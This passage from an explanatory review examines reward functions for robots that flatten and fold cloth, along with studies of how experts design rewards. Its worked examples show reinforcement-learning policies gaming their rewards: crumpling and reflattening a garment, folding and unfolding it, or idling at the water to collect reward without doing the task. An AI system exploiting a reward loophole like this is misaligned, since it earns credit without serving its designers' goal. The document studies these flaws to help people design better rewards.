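Three of the improvements clearly helped. The first was behavioural cloning, an extra training term that pulls the policy towards the demonstrator's action whenever the robot's own choice looks worse. The second was replaying the demonstrations more often than ordinary experience, since they would otherwise be a tiny part of the data. The third was making the policy network estimate the positions of the cloth's corners as well as choose actions. Starting some episodes from states in the demonstrations did not seem to help. Matas and colleagues suggest that cloning already let the robot complete whole folds early in training,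 which gave it more varied successes than repeated starts from similar states.

Starting states mattered more in the Lego experiment, where they determined whether the success-only reward worked at all, but that robot had no demonstrations to imitate. A robot needs some source of early successes, and once cloning supplies them, special starting states may add little. The towel evidence is weak, however, because each of these curves averages only two training runs.

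With everything included, the simulated robot succeeded in 90 per cent of diagonal folds. It also folded a large towel up to a strip of black tape in 86 per cent of attempts and hung a small towel on a hanger in 77 per cent. Each experiment took about a day on one graphics card. On the real arm, the tape fold ended within 15 cm of the mark in 90 per cent of 30 trials, within 10 cm in about 77 per cent and within 5 cm in 43 per cent. For the hanger, Matas and colleagues recorded how far each attempt got:

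| Hanging a towel on the real arm | Share of 30 trials |
|---|---|
| Gripper came within 5 cm of the cloth | 100% |
| Robot grasped the cloth | 76.6% |
| Cloth touched the top of the hanger | 70% |
| Cloth stayed up after release | 46.6% |

About as many trials failed at the last step as at the grasp. If touching the top of the hanger had counted as success, the success rate for the same trials would have been 70 per cent.

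In *Learning cloth manipulation with demonstrations*, Jangir, Torras and Alenyà (2019) worked on a simulated diagonal fold whose reward was 0 when the moving corner was close to the opposite one and −1 otherwise. They pointed out that several states of the cloth would earn the reward without completing the fold, for example if the other two corners had moved out of place. They thought adding those two corners to the reward would teach a cleaner fold.

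They also tested how strict the condition should be, using the simpler task of grasping a corner and taking it to a given point. The robot learned somewhat more easily when it could miss by up to 10 of the simulator's units rather than 5, though a looser condition would also allow worse folds. It still learned with 5 demonstrations instead of 40, but more slowly.

### Treating a failure as a success at something else

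Hindsight relabelling, introduced in 2017 as hindsight experience replay, lets a robot learn from failed attempts. If the robot drops a corner 12 cm short of its target, the attempt is still an example of how to put a corner where it landed. In *Dynamic Cloth Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jangir, Alenyà and Torras (2019) applied this method to a simulated napkin.

The policy takes the goal as an extra input, which here is the place where a corner should end up. In a failed attempt, the reward is −1 at every step, so it gives no information about which actions were useful. The algorithm then copies the attempt, replaces the goal with the spot where the corner actually landed, and recalculates the rewards. The steps where the corner lies at that spot now earn 0, so the copy is a success, and the networks train on it along with the original. After enough attempts that end in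 different places, the policy can also reach the places people ask for. Jangir, Alenyà and Torras took four substitute goals from later moments in the same attempt.

The method works only if the designer can compute the reward for any goal, and in their version the goal also had to stay fixed during an episode. These requirements limit what the designer can add to the reward. If the designer adds a condition on the other two corners, the substitute goal may have to include their positions as well. Jangir and colleagues had warned in their earlier report that changes to the reward must not break the relabelling.

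They compared three versions of the algorithm on three tasks. In the diagonal fold, the robot could hold the corner all the way to its goal. In a sideways fold, it could not reach the other half of the cloth and had to swing a free corner into place. In the last task, it had to swing a hanging cloth onto a table. They trained each version three times on each task.

With both demonstrations and relabelling, the robot learned all three tasks. With relabelling alone, it did about as well on the diagonal fold, though its learning was unstable, and much worse on the two tasks that needed a swing. In one of its poorer solutions to the diagonal fold, it grasped the cloth partway along and tried to swing the corner over. With demonstrations alone, its success rate stayed around 0 per cent on every task.

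That last result does not hold for every system. Matas and colleagues reached 90 per cent on a diagonal fold without relabelling, though they used a different simulator and made more additions to the algorithm. The napkin paper also reports, in its account of the method's development, that demonstrations without relabelling had solved the diagonal fold, which is hard to reconcile with the 0 per cent. The safest conclusion is that relabelling made a large difference in the napkin paper's system. That system's simulator also did not stop the cloth from passing through itself, and every episode began without wrinkles, so the success rates measure where the corners ended up, not how neat the fold was.

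Lee, Ward and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Arbitrary-Goal Fabric Folding with One Hour of Real Robot Experience*, used relabelling on a real robot with no demonstrations and no simulator. The robot made 300 random folds in a 30 cm tea towel, at 12 seconds each, and occasionally picked the towel up by the middle and dropped it to get a new starting shape. For each recorded fold, the algorithm randomly chose a photograph as the goal. Half the time it chose the photograph taken just after that fold and assigned a reward of 1, and half the time it chose another photograph from the collection and assigned a reward of 0. Training therefore required no hand-written test for whether the towel was folded.

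| Goal | Trained policy | Random folds |
|---|---|---|
| Small inward fold | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Double inward fold | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Four corners inward | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Triangle | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Folded straight twice | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Triangle folded twice | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The column for random folds shows that the designers put much of their knowledge into the robot's actions. Each action was a complete fold in which the robot grasped the towel at a chosen pixel, moved it in one of eight directions by 6.5, 13 or 26 cm, and let go, so even a robot that had learned nothing made a triangle in two trials out of ten. A robot that sets its joint velocities 20 times a second would almost never make one by chance.

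The full system used one network for all three of these distances, enlarging or shrinking the image to match each one. In the study's ablation, Lee, Ward and colleagues had the network learn the three distances separately from the same 300 folds. It then completed the double inward fold in two of ten trials and none of the other folds. The researchers did not test the system without relabelling, so its success can't be credited to relabelling alone.

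The two hardest goals required the robot to fold cloth that it had already folded. The photograph hides the lower layers, and the gripper had trouble grasping several layers at once. Relabelling may also have helped less here, since it can only turn outcomes that occur into goals, and random folds probably produce few neat double triangles. An earlier method made the same fold in 6 of 10 trials on one robot and 8 of 10 on another, but it used intermediate goals from a human demonstration, which in effect reintroduced stages.

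### What a success-only reward leaves to the designer

A success-only reward can be a single line of code, but in each of these experiments the designers had to do other work to make learning possible. The Lego robot needed a trained controller to set up its starting positions. The towel and napkin robots needed demonstrations. The tea-towel robot needed a set of actions that already looked like folding, and a routine for picking the towel up and dropping it. These additions can be easier to provide than a staged reward, since a person can demonstrate a fold without working out what a half-finished fold should be worth. They also don't change the definition of success, so they don't create new ways to earn reward without finishing.

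Most of these robots also needed a success test, which can take more effort to design than it seems. Lee, Devin and colleagues remark that everyone knows what a stack looks like, but that it is hard to define one for many shapes. In simulation, they could check whether the red object was touching the blue one and nothing else. Their real robots could not measure contact, so the test instead required the red object's centre to be within 3 cm of the blue one's sideways and at least 2.5 cm above it, with the gripper open. They needed three calibrated cameras and objects in three distinct colours to find the centres. They counted only stacks that were still standing at the end of the episode, because an object sometimes rested on another for a moment and then fell off.

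With cloth, even that may not be possible. Lee, Ward and colleagues considered testing success by measuring how much the towel's outline overlapped with the outline in the goal photograph, but decided against it because the measure is sensitive to the towel's starting position and doesn't capture the lower layers. Instead, they judged by eye whether the result was "visually consistent with the target image". A goal photograph also doesn't specify which differences matter. To make the robot ignore small shifts of the towel, they had to move and rotate the training images slightly at random, but they gave it no such guidance about creases.

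These experiments date from 2017 to 2021, and most of the learners in them started with no skill. Recent laundry robots tend to start from human demonstrations and use reinforcement learning to improve on them, as Gobano does with towels. A robot that can already fold some shirts gets a useful signal from a success-only reward, as the stacking robots did. Designers have also found other ways to measure partial progress. If the reward is −1 per step until the task is done, with no discounting, the return is minus the number of steps left. A network that estimates this number, like the one Amin and colleagues trained, therefore turns a success-only reward into a running measure of progress. Other teams train a network to recognize the stages of a fold from annotated video.

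## Measures of progress for flattening and folding cloth

A robot that starts with a crumpled shirt usually has to flatten it before folding it. Designers often reward the robot for each action that makes the shirt flatter, so they need a measure of flatness. For folding, they need a measure of how well the layers line up. Each of the measures below gives a good score to some cloth that a person would refold.

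### Coverage

Coverage compares the area that the camera sees with the area of the cloth when fully flat:

C = visible area / flat area

One overhead camera is enough to measure coverage, as long as the software can distinguish the cloth from the table and is given the cloth's area when flat. Researchers still use coverage to judge results. *RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (2026), for example, reports coverage and success rates for eight real garments.

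Seita, Ganapathi and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Imitation Learning of Sequential Fabric Smoothing From an Algorithmic Supervisor*, used a slightly different definition of coverage. They marked out a target area the size of the fabric and measured how much of it the fabric covered, so the fabric's position and rotation affect the result. A flat square cloth turned by 45 degrees about its centre has a coverage of 1 by the first definition and 0.83 by theirs.

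Neither version detects shallow wrinkles. Smooth ripples 5 mm high and 5 cm apart across a whole shirt would reduce its visible area by only about 2.4 per cent. *SpeedFolding* does not use coverage to decide when a shirt is ready to fold, because a shirt with high coverage can still have wrinkles or faults that spoil the fold.

Coverage can also fall when the robot does something useful. Seita and colleagues wrote a program that was given the exact position of every corner and pulled the one furthest from its target. If that corner lay under another layer, the program pulled the top layer above it, which usually lowered coverage but could bring the hidden corner closer to its target. From the hardest starting positions, the program raised average coverage from 41 to 95 per cent in fewer than five actions. One method in *Learning to Fold Real Garments with One Arm* (2022) learns to predict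 coverage and always takes the action with the best immediate result, so it would not choose a pull that lowers coverage if it predicted a gain from another action. A robot that adds up rewards over several actions can choose such a pull if later gains outweigh the loss.

### Overlap with a goal outline

Overlap, which researchers call intersection over union, compares the outline of the cloth with the outline of the goal:

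U = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one

Measuring overlap with the goal (intersection over union) requires the same camera as coverage, plus an image of the goal. A perfectly flat 30 cm towel lying 3 cm to one side of its goal has an overlap of only 0.82. *LaGarNet* (Kadi and Terzić, 2025), a system for flattening garments, uses the maximum overlap, presumably the best match over different positions and rotations of the goal outline.

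In flattening, overlap is never higher than coverage, and the two are equal when the whole cloth lies inside the goal outline. Overlap therefore adds information only when some cloth lies outside the goal, for example when a sleeve points the wrong way. A shirt lying face down has nearly the same outline as one lying face up, so it scores about as well. A shirt whose back is bunched up under a flat front may also score well.

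### Learned smoothness

For wrinkles, *SpeedFolding* uses a neural network trained on examples of smooth garments. From an overhead image with colour and depth, the network estimates the probability p that the garment is smooth enough to fold. The reward for an action combines the changes in coverage and in this probability:

r = max(tanh(αΔC + βΔp), 0)

Here Δ is the change caused by the action, and α and β are weights the designers tuned. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and the max replaces negative rewards with zero.

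While the shirt is badly crumpled, p probably stays close to zero, so coverage guides the early actions and smoothness matters more near the end. The robot learned from 4,300 actions on real garments, including some chosen by people, and folded garments from a crumpled start with a 93 per cent success rate. A learned measure depends on its training examples, so it might be wrong for a bold print that hides wrinkles from the camera or a fabric unlike any in the training set.

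### Distance to a canonical shape

In a simulator, the reward can compare each point on the cloth with where it should be. Canberk, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Cloth Funnels*, trained a two-armed robot to bring each garment into a standard shape, such as a T for shirts, at a chosen place on the table. The simplest reward is minus the average distance between the points v of the garment and the matching points g of the goal:

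R = −‖g − v‖

This reward gives too much weight to position. Suppose a shirt lies 5 cm from its goal and has one sleeve folded inwards. If the sleeve contains a tenth of the points and they are on average 30 cm out of place, unfolding it reduces the average distance by about 3 cm, while sliding the whole shirt to its goal reduces it by about 5 cm. Canberk and colleagues found that small corrections to the shape counted for too little and that the robot could get stuck with a badly shaped garment in roughly the right place.

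Their solution is to move and rotate the goal until it fits the garment as well as possible, which gives a second set of goal points g′. The distance from v to g′ measures errors of shape, and the distance from g′ to g measures errors of position:

R = −(1 − α)‖v − g′‖ − α‖g′ − g‖

The fit excludes points more than 0.3 times the garment's size from the goal, so that a folded sleeve doesn't pull the fit sideways. The robot's reward for an action is the change in R, much like the change in a potential function.

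One policy was trained on the plain distance and another on the split reward, and both were then tested on severely crumpled garments. The distances in the table are fractions of the garment's size.

| After 10 actions | Trained on plain distance | Trained on split reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance to goal | 0.093 | 0.075 |
| Position error | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Shape error | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Overlap with goal | 0.684 | 0.728 |
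| Coverage | 0.879 | 0.887 |

The policy trained on the split reward reached a lower plain distance than the policy trained to reduce that distance directly. A reward can therefore match the designer's measure exactly and still be a poor way to improve it. The gain may come partly from the network, since splitting the reward let it learn about shape and position separately. Coverage hardly differed between the two policies, so a study that reported only coverage would have missed most of the improvement.

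On a real table, the robot cannot compute these distances because the match between visible points and goal points is unknown. The measure also scores skirts and dresses too low, because a skirt turned about its own axis looks the same even though all its points have moved. It can score shirts too high, because Canberk and colleagues also accept the mirror image of the goal. Turning a shirt over swaps its left and right sides as seen from above, so a shirt lying face down should score about as well as one lying face up.

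*Learning Efficient Robotic Garment Manipulation with Standardization* (2025) claims that the robot can still get stuck with the *Cloth Funnels* reward and proposes a version that measures distances in two dimensions. In 50 trials on long-sleeved garments, the new system achieved higher coverage and overlap in fewer actions. But the trials compared complete systems, so the reward may not account for all of the difference.

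### Orientation

Learning2Unfold, a system from 2023, rewards a garment for lying the right way round. Kadi and Terzić give its orientation reward as

R = 1 − tanh²(θ), where θ = α|θ_P| + (1 − α)|θ_F|

θ_P is the angle between the garment and its goal on the table, and θ_F measures how far the garment is from having the correct side down. With θ in radians, this reward is 0.97 at 10 degrees, 0.16 at 90 degrees and 0.01 at 180 degrees. It therefore changes little between 90 and 180 degrees, and a robot with a badly turned shirt gains little from turning it partway back.

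A simulator can supply both angles, but a real robot has to estimate them from an image, and a crumpled shirt has no single direction or upper side. A wrinkled shirt can also earn the maximum orientation reward, so Learning2Unfold combines it with coverage.

### Overlap of the two halves

For folding, *AdaFold* (Longhini, Welle and colleagues, 2024) measures how well one half of a cloth covers the other. It uses the overlap formula again, but compares the two halves of the cloth, seen from above, instead of the cloth and its goal. The robot starts with the cloth in its gripper. At each step, it uses a learned model to predict the results of 100 candidate movements, then combines the movements, giving most weight to the best.

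Because the upper half hides the lower one during the fold, the system records the lower half beforehand and assumes that friction keeps it in place. It also labels the two halves while the cloth is flat, and video-tracking software follows the labels as the cloth moves. Longhini and colleagues checked the overlap estimates on recordings of real folds that they had labelled by hand. With two cameras, the average error was 0.04 with the labels and 0.21 without them. With only the front camera, it was 0.09 with labels and 0.39 without. Since overlap runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.39 could make a barely folded cloth look nearly half folded.

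Using the recorded outline also keeps the robot from scoring well by scrunching the cloth into a small pile. This could work if the system measured both halves as they currently lie, but a small pile cannot cover the full-sized outline. The score can still be wrong if the cloth slips. If it slides 2 cm during the fold, an upper half that lands exactly on the recorded outline gets a perfect score but misses the real lower half by 2 cm. The system therefore penalizes moving the gripper outside the area where the cloth first lay, because such a movement tends to drag the whole cloth.

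Longhini and colleagues also gave more weight to overlap late in the fold, because a robot that lines up the halves as fast as possible can end with a worse fold. Each predicted step counts twice as much as the one before it, so over 12 steps the last counts about 2,000 times as much as the first. The final overlap fell when they counted only the last step, removed the drag penalty, or made the penalty ten times larger. In simulation, the full system reached an average overlap of 0.83 on the cloth it had trained on, compared with 0.41 for a fixed triangular path. On five real cloths, its averages ranged from 0.65 to 0.81.

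Petrík and Kyrki (2019), in *Feedback-based Fabric Strip Folding*, measured the same kind of alignment in one dimension. Their robot folded a 60 cm strip of fabric, and the final reward was minus the distance by which the layers were out of line when they first touched. They chose that moment because friction makes the layers hard to shift after contact.

The reward was minus infinity if the layers never touched, so Petrík and Kyrki added shaping to guide the gripper towards a first touch. They also penalized sideways force, which makes a strip slip, and set the penalty by hand so that alignment mattered more than force. On ten real fabrics the misalignment stayed under 20 mm, compared with averages of about 37 mm and 63 mm for two standard paths. They fixed the free end of the strip in these tests, so the results do not show whether the force penalty prevents slipping.

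### Coverage has to rise and then fall

A towel might have a coverage of 0.4 when crumpled, 1 when flat, 0.5 when folded in half and 0.25 when folded again. If the robot's reward is the change in coverage, it gains 0.6 by flattening the towel and loses 0.75 by folding it twice, so it does best to stop when the towel is flat. If the designer replaces the losses with zero, folding is no longer penalized, but the robot can now gain reward overall by folding the towel and unfolding it.

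Reversing the sign of a coverage reward for the whole task would reward the robot for leaving the towel crumpled. A target coverage of 0.5 also fails, since a crumpled towel can meet it too. The reward function has to depend on which part of the task the robot is doing.

In *SpeedFolding*, the robot stops flattening once the smoothness network classifies the garment as smooth enough. It then follows folding lines that the user supplied, so folding needs no reward. *Robot Deformable Object Manipulation via NMPC-generated Demonstrations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats flattening and folding as separate tasks, with a target coverage of 1 for flattening and 0.5 for folding a square cloth in half. A shirt that needs several folds would need a new target for each one, and its target area would depend on how far the sleeves overlap the body.

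### A flattening reward worked through

Kadi and Terzić based their reward on the one in *SpeedFolding* but replaced learned smoothness with overlap, so they did not have to train a smoothness network:

r = max(tanh(ΔC + 2ΔU), 0)

If an action raises coverage from 0.60 to 0.80 and overlap from 0.50 to 0.65, the sum in brackets is 0.20 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.50, and the reward is tanh(0.50), or about 0.46.

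If the next action crumples the garment back to where it was, the sum is −0.50. The max prevents this from cancelling the 0.46 the robot had just earned, so the robot can earn another 0.46 by flattening the garment again. Over 20 actions, it could in principle earn 4.6 this way and leave the garment as crumpled as at the start. The same clipping does less harm in *SpeedFolding*, where the robot appears to choose each action for its immediate reward, because crumpling earns nothing immediately.

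Removing the max would not close the loophole completely, because tanh shrinks large changes more than small ones. If one action lowers the sum by 1, the robot loses 0.76. If it then recovers in five equal steps of 0.2, it gets about 0.20 for each, or 0.99 in total, a net gain of about 0.23. A reward equal to the plain change in C + 2U would cancel exactly over such a cycle, apart from discounting.

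Kadi and Terzić added two rules to protect garments that are already nearly flat. An action earns 0.7 whenever it ends with a coverage of at least 0.95, even if nothing has changed. It earns 0 if coverage falls from above 0.9 to below 0.9. The first rule has more effect, because the max already sets the reward for most losses of coverage to zero, so the second rule matters only if overlap rises enough to outweigh the fall in coverage.

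Keeping the garment flat for 20 actions earns 14, or 0.7 per action, about three times as much as the crumpling cycle. No other cycle does better than staying flat. Even if the robot could crumple a garment to nothing in one action and spread it out again in two, each spreading action would earn at most about 0.9, for an average of about 0.60 over the three actions.

The 0.7 depends only on coverage, so the rippled shirt with a coverage of 0.976 would earn it at every step. If the reward covered both flattening and folding, the 0.7 would also bring back the problem of the half-folded shirt, because folding would have to earn the robot more than the 14 it could get by leaving the shirt flat for 20 actions. Here flattening is the entire task, so rewarding the robot for keeping the garment flat is reasonable.

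### Results in simulation and on real garments

Kadi and Terzić counted a trial as a success if the garment reached 90 per cent coverage and 80 per cent overlap. In simulation, their system flattened long-sleeved T-shirts in 23 of 30 trials within 30 actions, with average coverage of 94 per cent and average overlap of 80 per cent. People who chose the grasping and placing points on a screen succeeded in 29 of 30. The *Cloth Funnels* system succeeded in 2 of 30, but Kadi and Terzić had switched off its flinging motion so that every system used the same kind of action.

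They then ran the system on a real one-armed robot with four garments, allowing 20 actions per trial:

| Garment | Average coverage | Average overlap | Successes | Successes with a person choosing the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-sleeved T-shirt | 87.7% | 77.6% | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Trousers | 85.4% | 77.9% | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Dress | 84.9% | 73.3% | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Skirt | 92.8% | 87.8% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

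The robot succeeded six times with the T-shirt but only once with the trousers, although average coverage was only about two percentage points lower for the trousers. Average coverage can be similar even when many more garments of one type fall just short of the standard. If success had depended on coverage alone, the total would have been 20 of 40 instead of 17, because one pair of trousers and two dresses were spread widely enough but did not match the goal outline.

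The robot also tended to spoil garments that were nearly flat, even though the 0.7 was meant to prevent this. Kadi and Terzić trace the problem to the robot's learned planning model. The robot chooses actions by the rewards this model predicts, and the model sometimes mispredicts the next reward. Correcting the reward function would not fix these errors. Kadi and Terzić also did not require the robot to tell the front of a garment from the back, so a trial could succeed with either side facing up.

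### Constants set by hand

Wang and colleagues trained a robot to fold and flatten a square cloth with sides of 24 cm. For a diagonal fold, they add up three errors to get a total error e: the distance between the two corners that should meet, the error in the distance between the other two corners, and the difference between the coverage and 0.5. The rewards are

- 100 − 200e at the end of the episode
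- 3 for an earlier action that reduces e by more than a set threshold
- −3 for an earlier action that increases e by more than the threshold
- 0 for any other action before the end.

The final reward for a fold is 100 − 200 × error, so a perfect fold earns 100 and a fold with an error of 0.1 earns 80. The constants may come from the flattening task, where the final reward is 200C − 100, which ranges from −100 when no cloth is visible (C = 0) to 100 when the cloth is flat (C = 1).

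The choice of units also affects how heavily the formula penalises corner gaps relative to errors in coverage, because it adds distances to a fraction of an area. With distances in metres, a corner gap of 1 cm lowers the score by 2 points, as much as an error of one percentage point in coverage. If Wang and colleagues had measured in centimetres, the same gap would have lowered it by 200 points. The formula also penalises wrinkles only lightly. Ripples that remove 2.4 per cent of a folded cloth's visible area would lower the score by only 2.4 points out of 100.

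The rewards of 3 and −3 have a loophole, because the robot could make the fold worse in steps too small to trigger the penalty and then earn 3 for one large improvement. The episodes are too short for this to matter much. A diagonal fold allows two actions, so the robot can earn the 3 only once. Flattening allows ten actions, so these rewards can total at most 27, as much as 13.5 percentage points of coverage add to the final reward. In a longer task, earning the 3 repeatedly could be worth more than finishing well.

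Changing the constants might also affect the learning algorithm. Early in training, the algorithm pushes the estimated value of a demonstrated action at least 100 above that of the robot's own choice. Multiplying every reward by 10 would leave the best policy unchanged, but the margin of 100 would be ten times smaller relative to the rewards.

Other designers chose their constants in different ways. Canberk and colleagues report that α = 0.6 worked best in their experiments. This value gives position more weight than shape, although they describe the split as a way to emphasize shape. Kadi and Terzić chose 0.7 because the largest rewards from their original formula were around that value. Petrík and Kyrki set their force penalty by hand. These methods can help a robot learn, but none establishes how many centimetres of misalignment a customer would accept to avoid a wrinkle.

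### Few comparisons under one algorithm

Wang and colleagues reported success rates of 83.3 per cent for diagonal folds, 80 per cent for folds along the central axis and 100 per cent for flattening on a real robot. Their experiments varied parts of the learning algorithm and the number of demonstrations but not the reward, so they do not show whether other constants in the reward would have worked better. The algorithm can make a large difference. In *AdaFold*, another learner trained on the same data with the same reward reached an overlap of 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the full system.

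Few cloth studies compare rewards while keeping everything else the same. Apart from the two-reward test in *Cloth Funnels*, the main example is from Kadi and Terzić, who trained their own algorithm on five rewards and tested each version in simulation, with 30 trials for each of four garment types. The five were their own reward, the same reward without its two added rules, the rewards from *Cloth Funnels* and Learning2Unfold, and one from an earlier towel-flattening system. Their full reward did best, and the added rules helped considerably.

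This test favours their reward in two ways. They judged the results by coverage and overlap, the quantities their reward measures, while the *Cloth Funnels* and Learning2Unfold rewards also give credit for position or orientation. Some of the other rewards were also designed for different robots and actions. *Cloth Funnels*, for example, used two arms and could fling a garment open, whereas the robot in this test could only pick up one point of the cloth at a time and put it down.

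## Studies of how experts design rewards

Designers set many of the constants in the cloth rewards by hand, and they seldom describe how. In 2023, Booth and colleagues studied this process by surveying practitioners, testing thousands of rewards for a small game, and watching 30 people design a reward for the same game.

The survey covered 24 practitioners from two US research universities and the AI research divisions of two large companies. All had designed a reward function in the past year, 12 of them most recently for a robotics task. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error, which usually means training a policy, watching what it does, changing the reward and training again. Only ten had written their first version by specifying a performance objective, while 15 had started from someone else's reward and 15 from intuition (they could give more than one answer).

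Thirteen designers had changed the reward because learning had stalled at poor performance, and seven because the policy had found a loophole. Designers therefore edit the same formula both to speed up learning and to correct the description of the task. Only two had checked a reward by scoring example attempts, which needs no training.

### A game with four numbers

In the game Hungry Thirsty, a program moves around a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some of the squares. At each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. Eating removes hunger for one step, but the program can eat only when it is not thirsty. After it drinks, thirst has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step. The aim is to be fed for as many steps as possible, so the best policy is to go to the water when thirsty and to the food otherwise.

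A reward for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The success-only reward is 1 when the program is fed and 0 when it is hungry. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and excluded rewards that plainly favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 candidates.

They trained a Q-learning program on each candidate ten times, for 2,000 episodes each time, and counted the fed steps over the whole of training. They repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts an estimate). For a smaller set of 107 rewards, they compared Q-learning with three deep learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. They then ranked the rewards under each setting and measured how well the rankings agreed:

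| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

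The measure is Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two settings put every pair of rewards in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two settings agree on about 53.5 per cent of pairs, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. One reward gave 0.1 when the program was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further training runs, programs trained with it were fed for about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 6 with 0.99.

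Booth and colleagues use the term "reward overfitting" for a reward that does better than some alternative under the settings its designer used but worse than that alternative over a wider range of settings.

The correlations probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. With ten runs per reward, the scores are quite noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. In the first ten runs, one reward scored 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a gap a little over half as large. Counting fed steps throughout training also penalizes rewards that lead to a good policy slowly.

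Some rewards did well under several settings. The best reward for a discount factor of 0.99 gave 0.5 when the program was fed and −0.05 when it was hungry. At discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, it did at least as well as the rewards that had ranked first, but at the higher learning rate it fell about 30 per cent short of the best. This reward is the success-only reward multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, neither the scaling nor the subtraction affects which policy is best. The plain success-only reward ranked first among the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. A reward that stays close to the task may be less sensitive to settings, at least in a game where success is common enough to learn from.

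These results weaken the few existing comparisons of rewards for cloth. Kadi and Terzić tested five flattening rewards with their own algorithm, and the ranking might have been different with another algorithm.

### Thirty experts and an hour each

The 30 participants in the observation study came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. The software plotted the number of fed steps, so participants could see the true measure of success as well as their own reward. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4-by-4 grid.

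Participants tried 4.1 rewards on average. Nearly all (97 per cent) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the success-only reward.

To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained new agents on each participant's rewards, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted a final reward as overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, one of the participant's other rewards beat it by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted by this test. The test is easy to fail, because three algorithms and several discarded rewards give many chances for one to beat the final choice. When the researchers compared averages over all three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46 per cent)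 had overfitted.

One participant tried a reward that produced about 28 fed steps per episode with DDQN, but then submitted one that produced about 0.2. The submitted reward used the values −5, 15, 5 and 100, while the earlier one used −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1. The larger scale may have caused much of the drop, because very large rewards can destabilize neural network training.

The study also tested whether each submitted reward described the task correctly. Hungry Thirsty is small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy without trial and error. Booth and colleagues did this for every submitted reward and checked whether the resulting policy ate as much as the best policy under the success-only reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. The other 16 participants, or 53 per cent, had written a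 reward whose best policy failed the test in at least one layout. At least 11 of those 16 rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, so a designer who tested only those layouts would not have noticed the problem.

### Scoring states when the algorithm adds them up

Most participants (83 per cent) set the four numbers by judging how good each state was. One reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. This produced the following reward:

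| State | Success-only reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

The ranking sounds sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink until the episode ends. Suppose that the food is nine steps away, as it is in the hardest layout of the smaller grid. The program walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, gets thirsty and walks back. It earns roughly

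9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

over 28 steps. If it stays at the water and constant drinking keeps thirst away, it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. And that was a lucky trip, since thirst sets in before the program reaches the food on about 61 per cent of such walks.

Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate. One of them noted that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the program at the water, yet gave that state 0.5. The same participant gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and 1 for being fed and not thirsty. With food three steps away, eating the same ten meals earns about 11.4 over 16 steps, compared with 8 for staying at the water. With food nine steps away, it earns about 14.05 over 28 steps, compared with 14. Counting the interrupted walks makes staying at the water better in this second layout, so the reward works only in the first.

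The same reasoning could easily produce a bad folding reward. Suppose a designer gives −1 per step for a crumpled shirt, 0.3 for a flat one and 1 for a folded one. The shirt is flat and 100 steps remain. An attempt to fold it takes ten steps, which earn no reward, and a failed attempt leaves the shirt crumpled for the other 90. Leaving the shirt flat earns 30. Attempting the fold earns 90 if it succeeds and −90 if it fails, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the robot succeeds more than two thirds of the time. A robot that is just starting to learn would fail too often, so it would earn more by leaving the shirt flat and would get no practice at folding.

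### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Published rewards have similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They examined ten of these closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for details that the publications left out. They also proposed eight checks for a reward function, which the right-hand column here applies to folding:

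| Warning sign | What it could look like in folding |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The robot earns a bonus each time it grasps the hem |
| Ranking that people would reject | A crumpled towel scores higher than a slightly crooked fold |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | Tearing a shirt costs too little |
| Loophole that a policy can learn | The robot folds and unfolds to earn the same reward again |
| Missing outcome | Nothing in the reward depends on creases |
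| Outcome counted twice | Two terms both penalize the same bunched sleeve |
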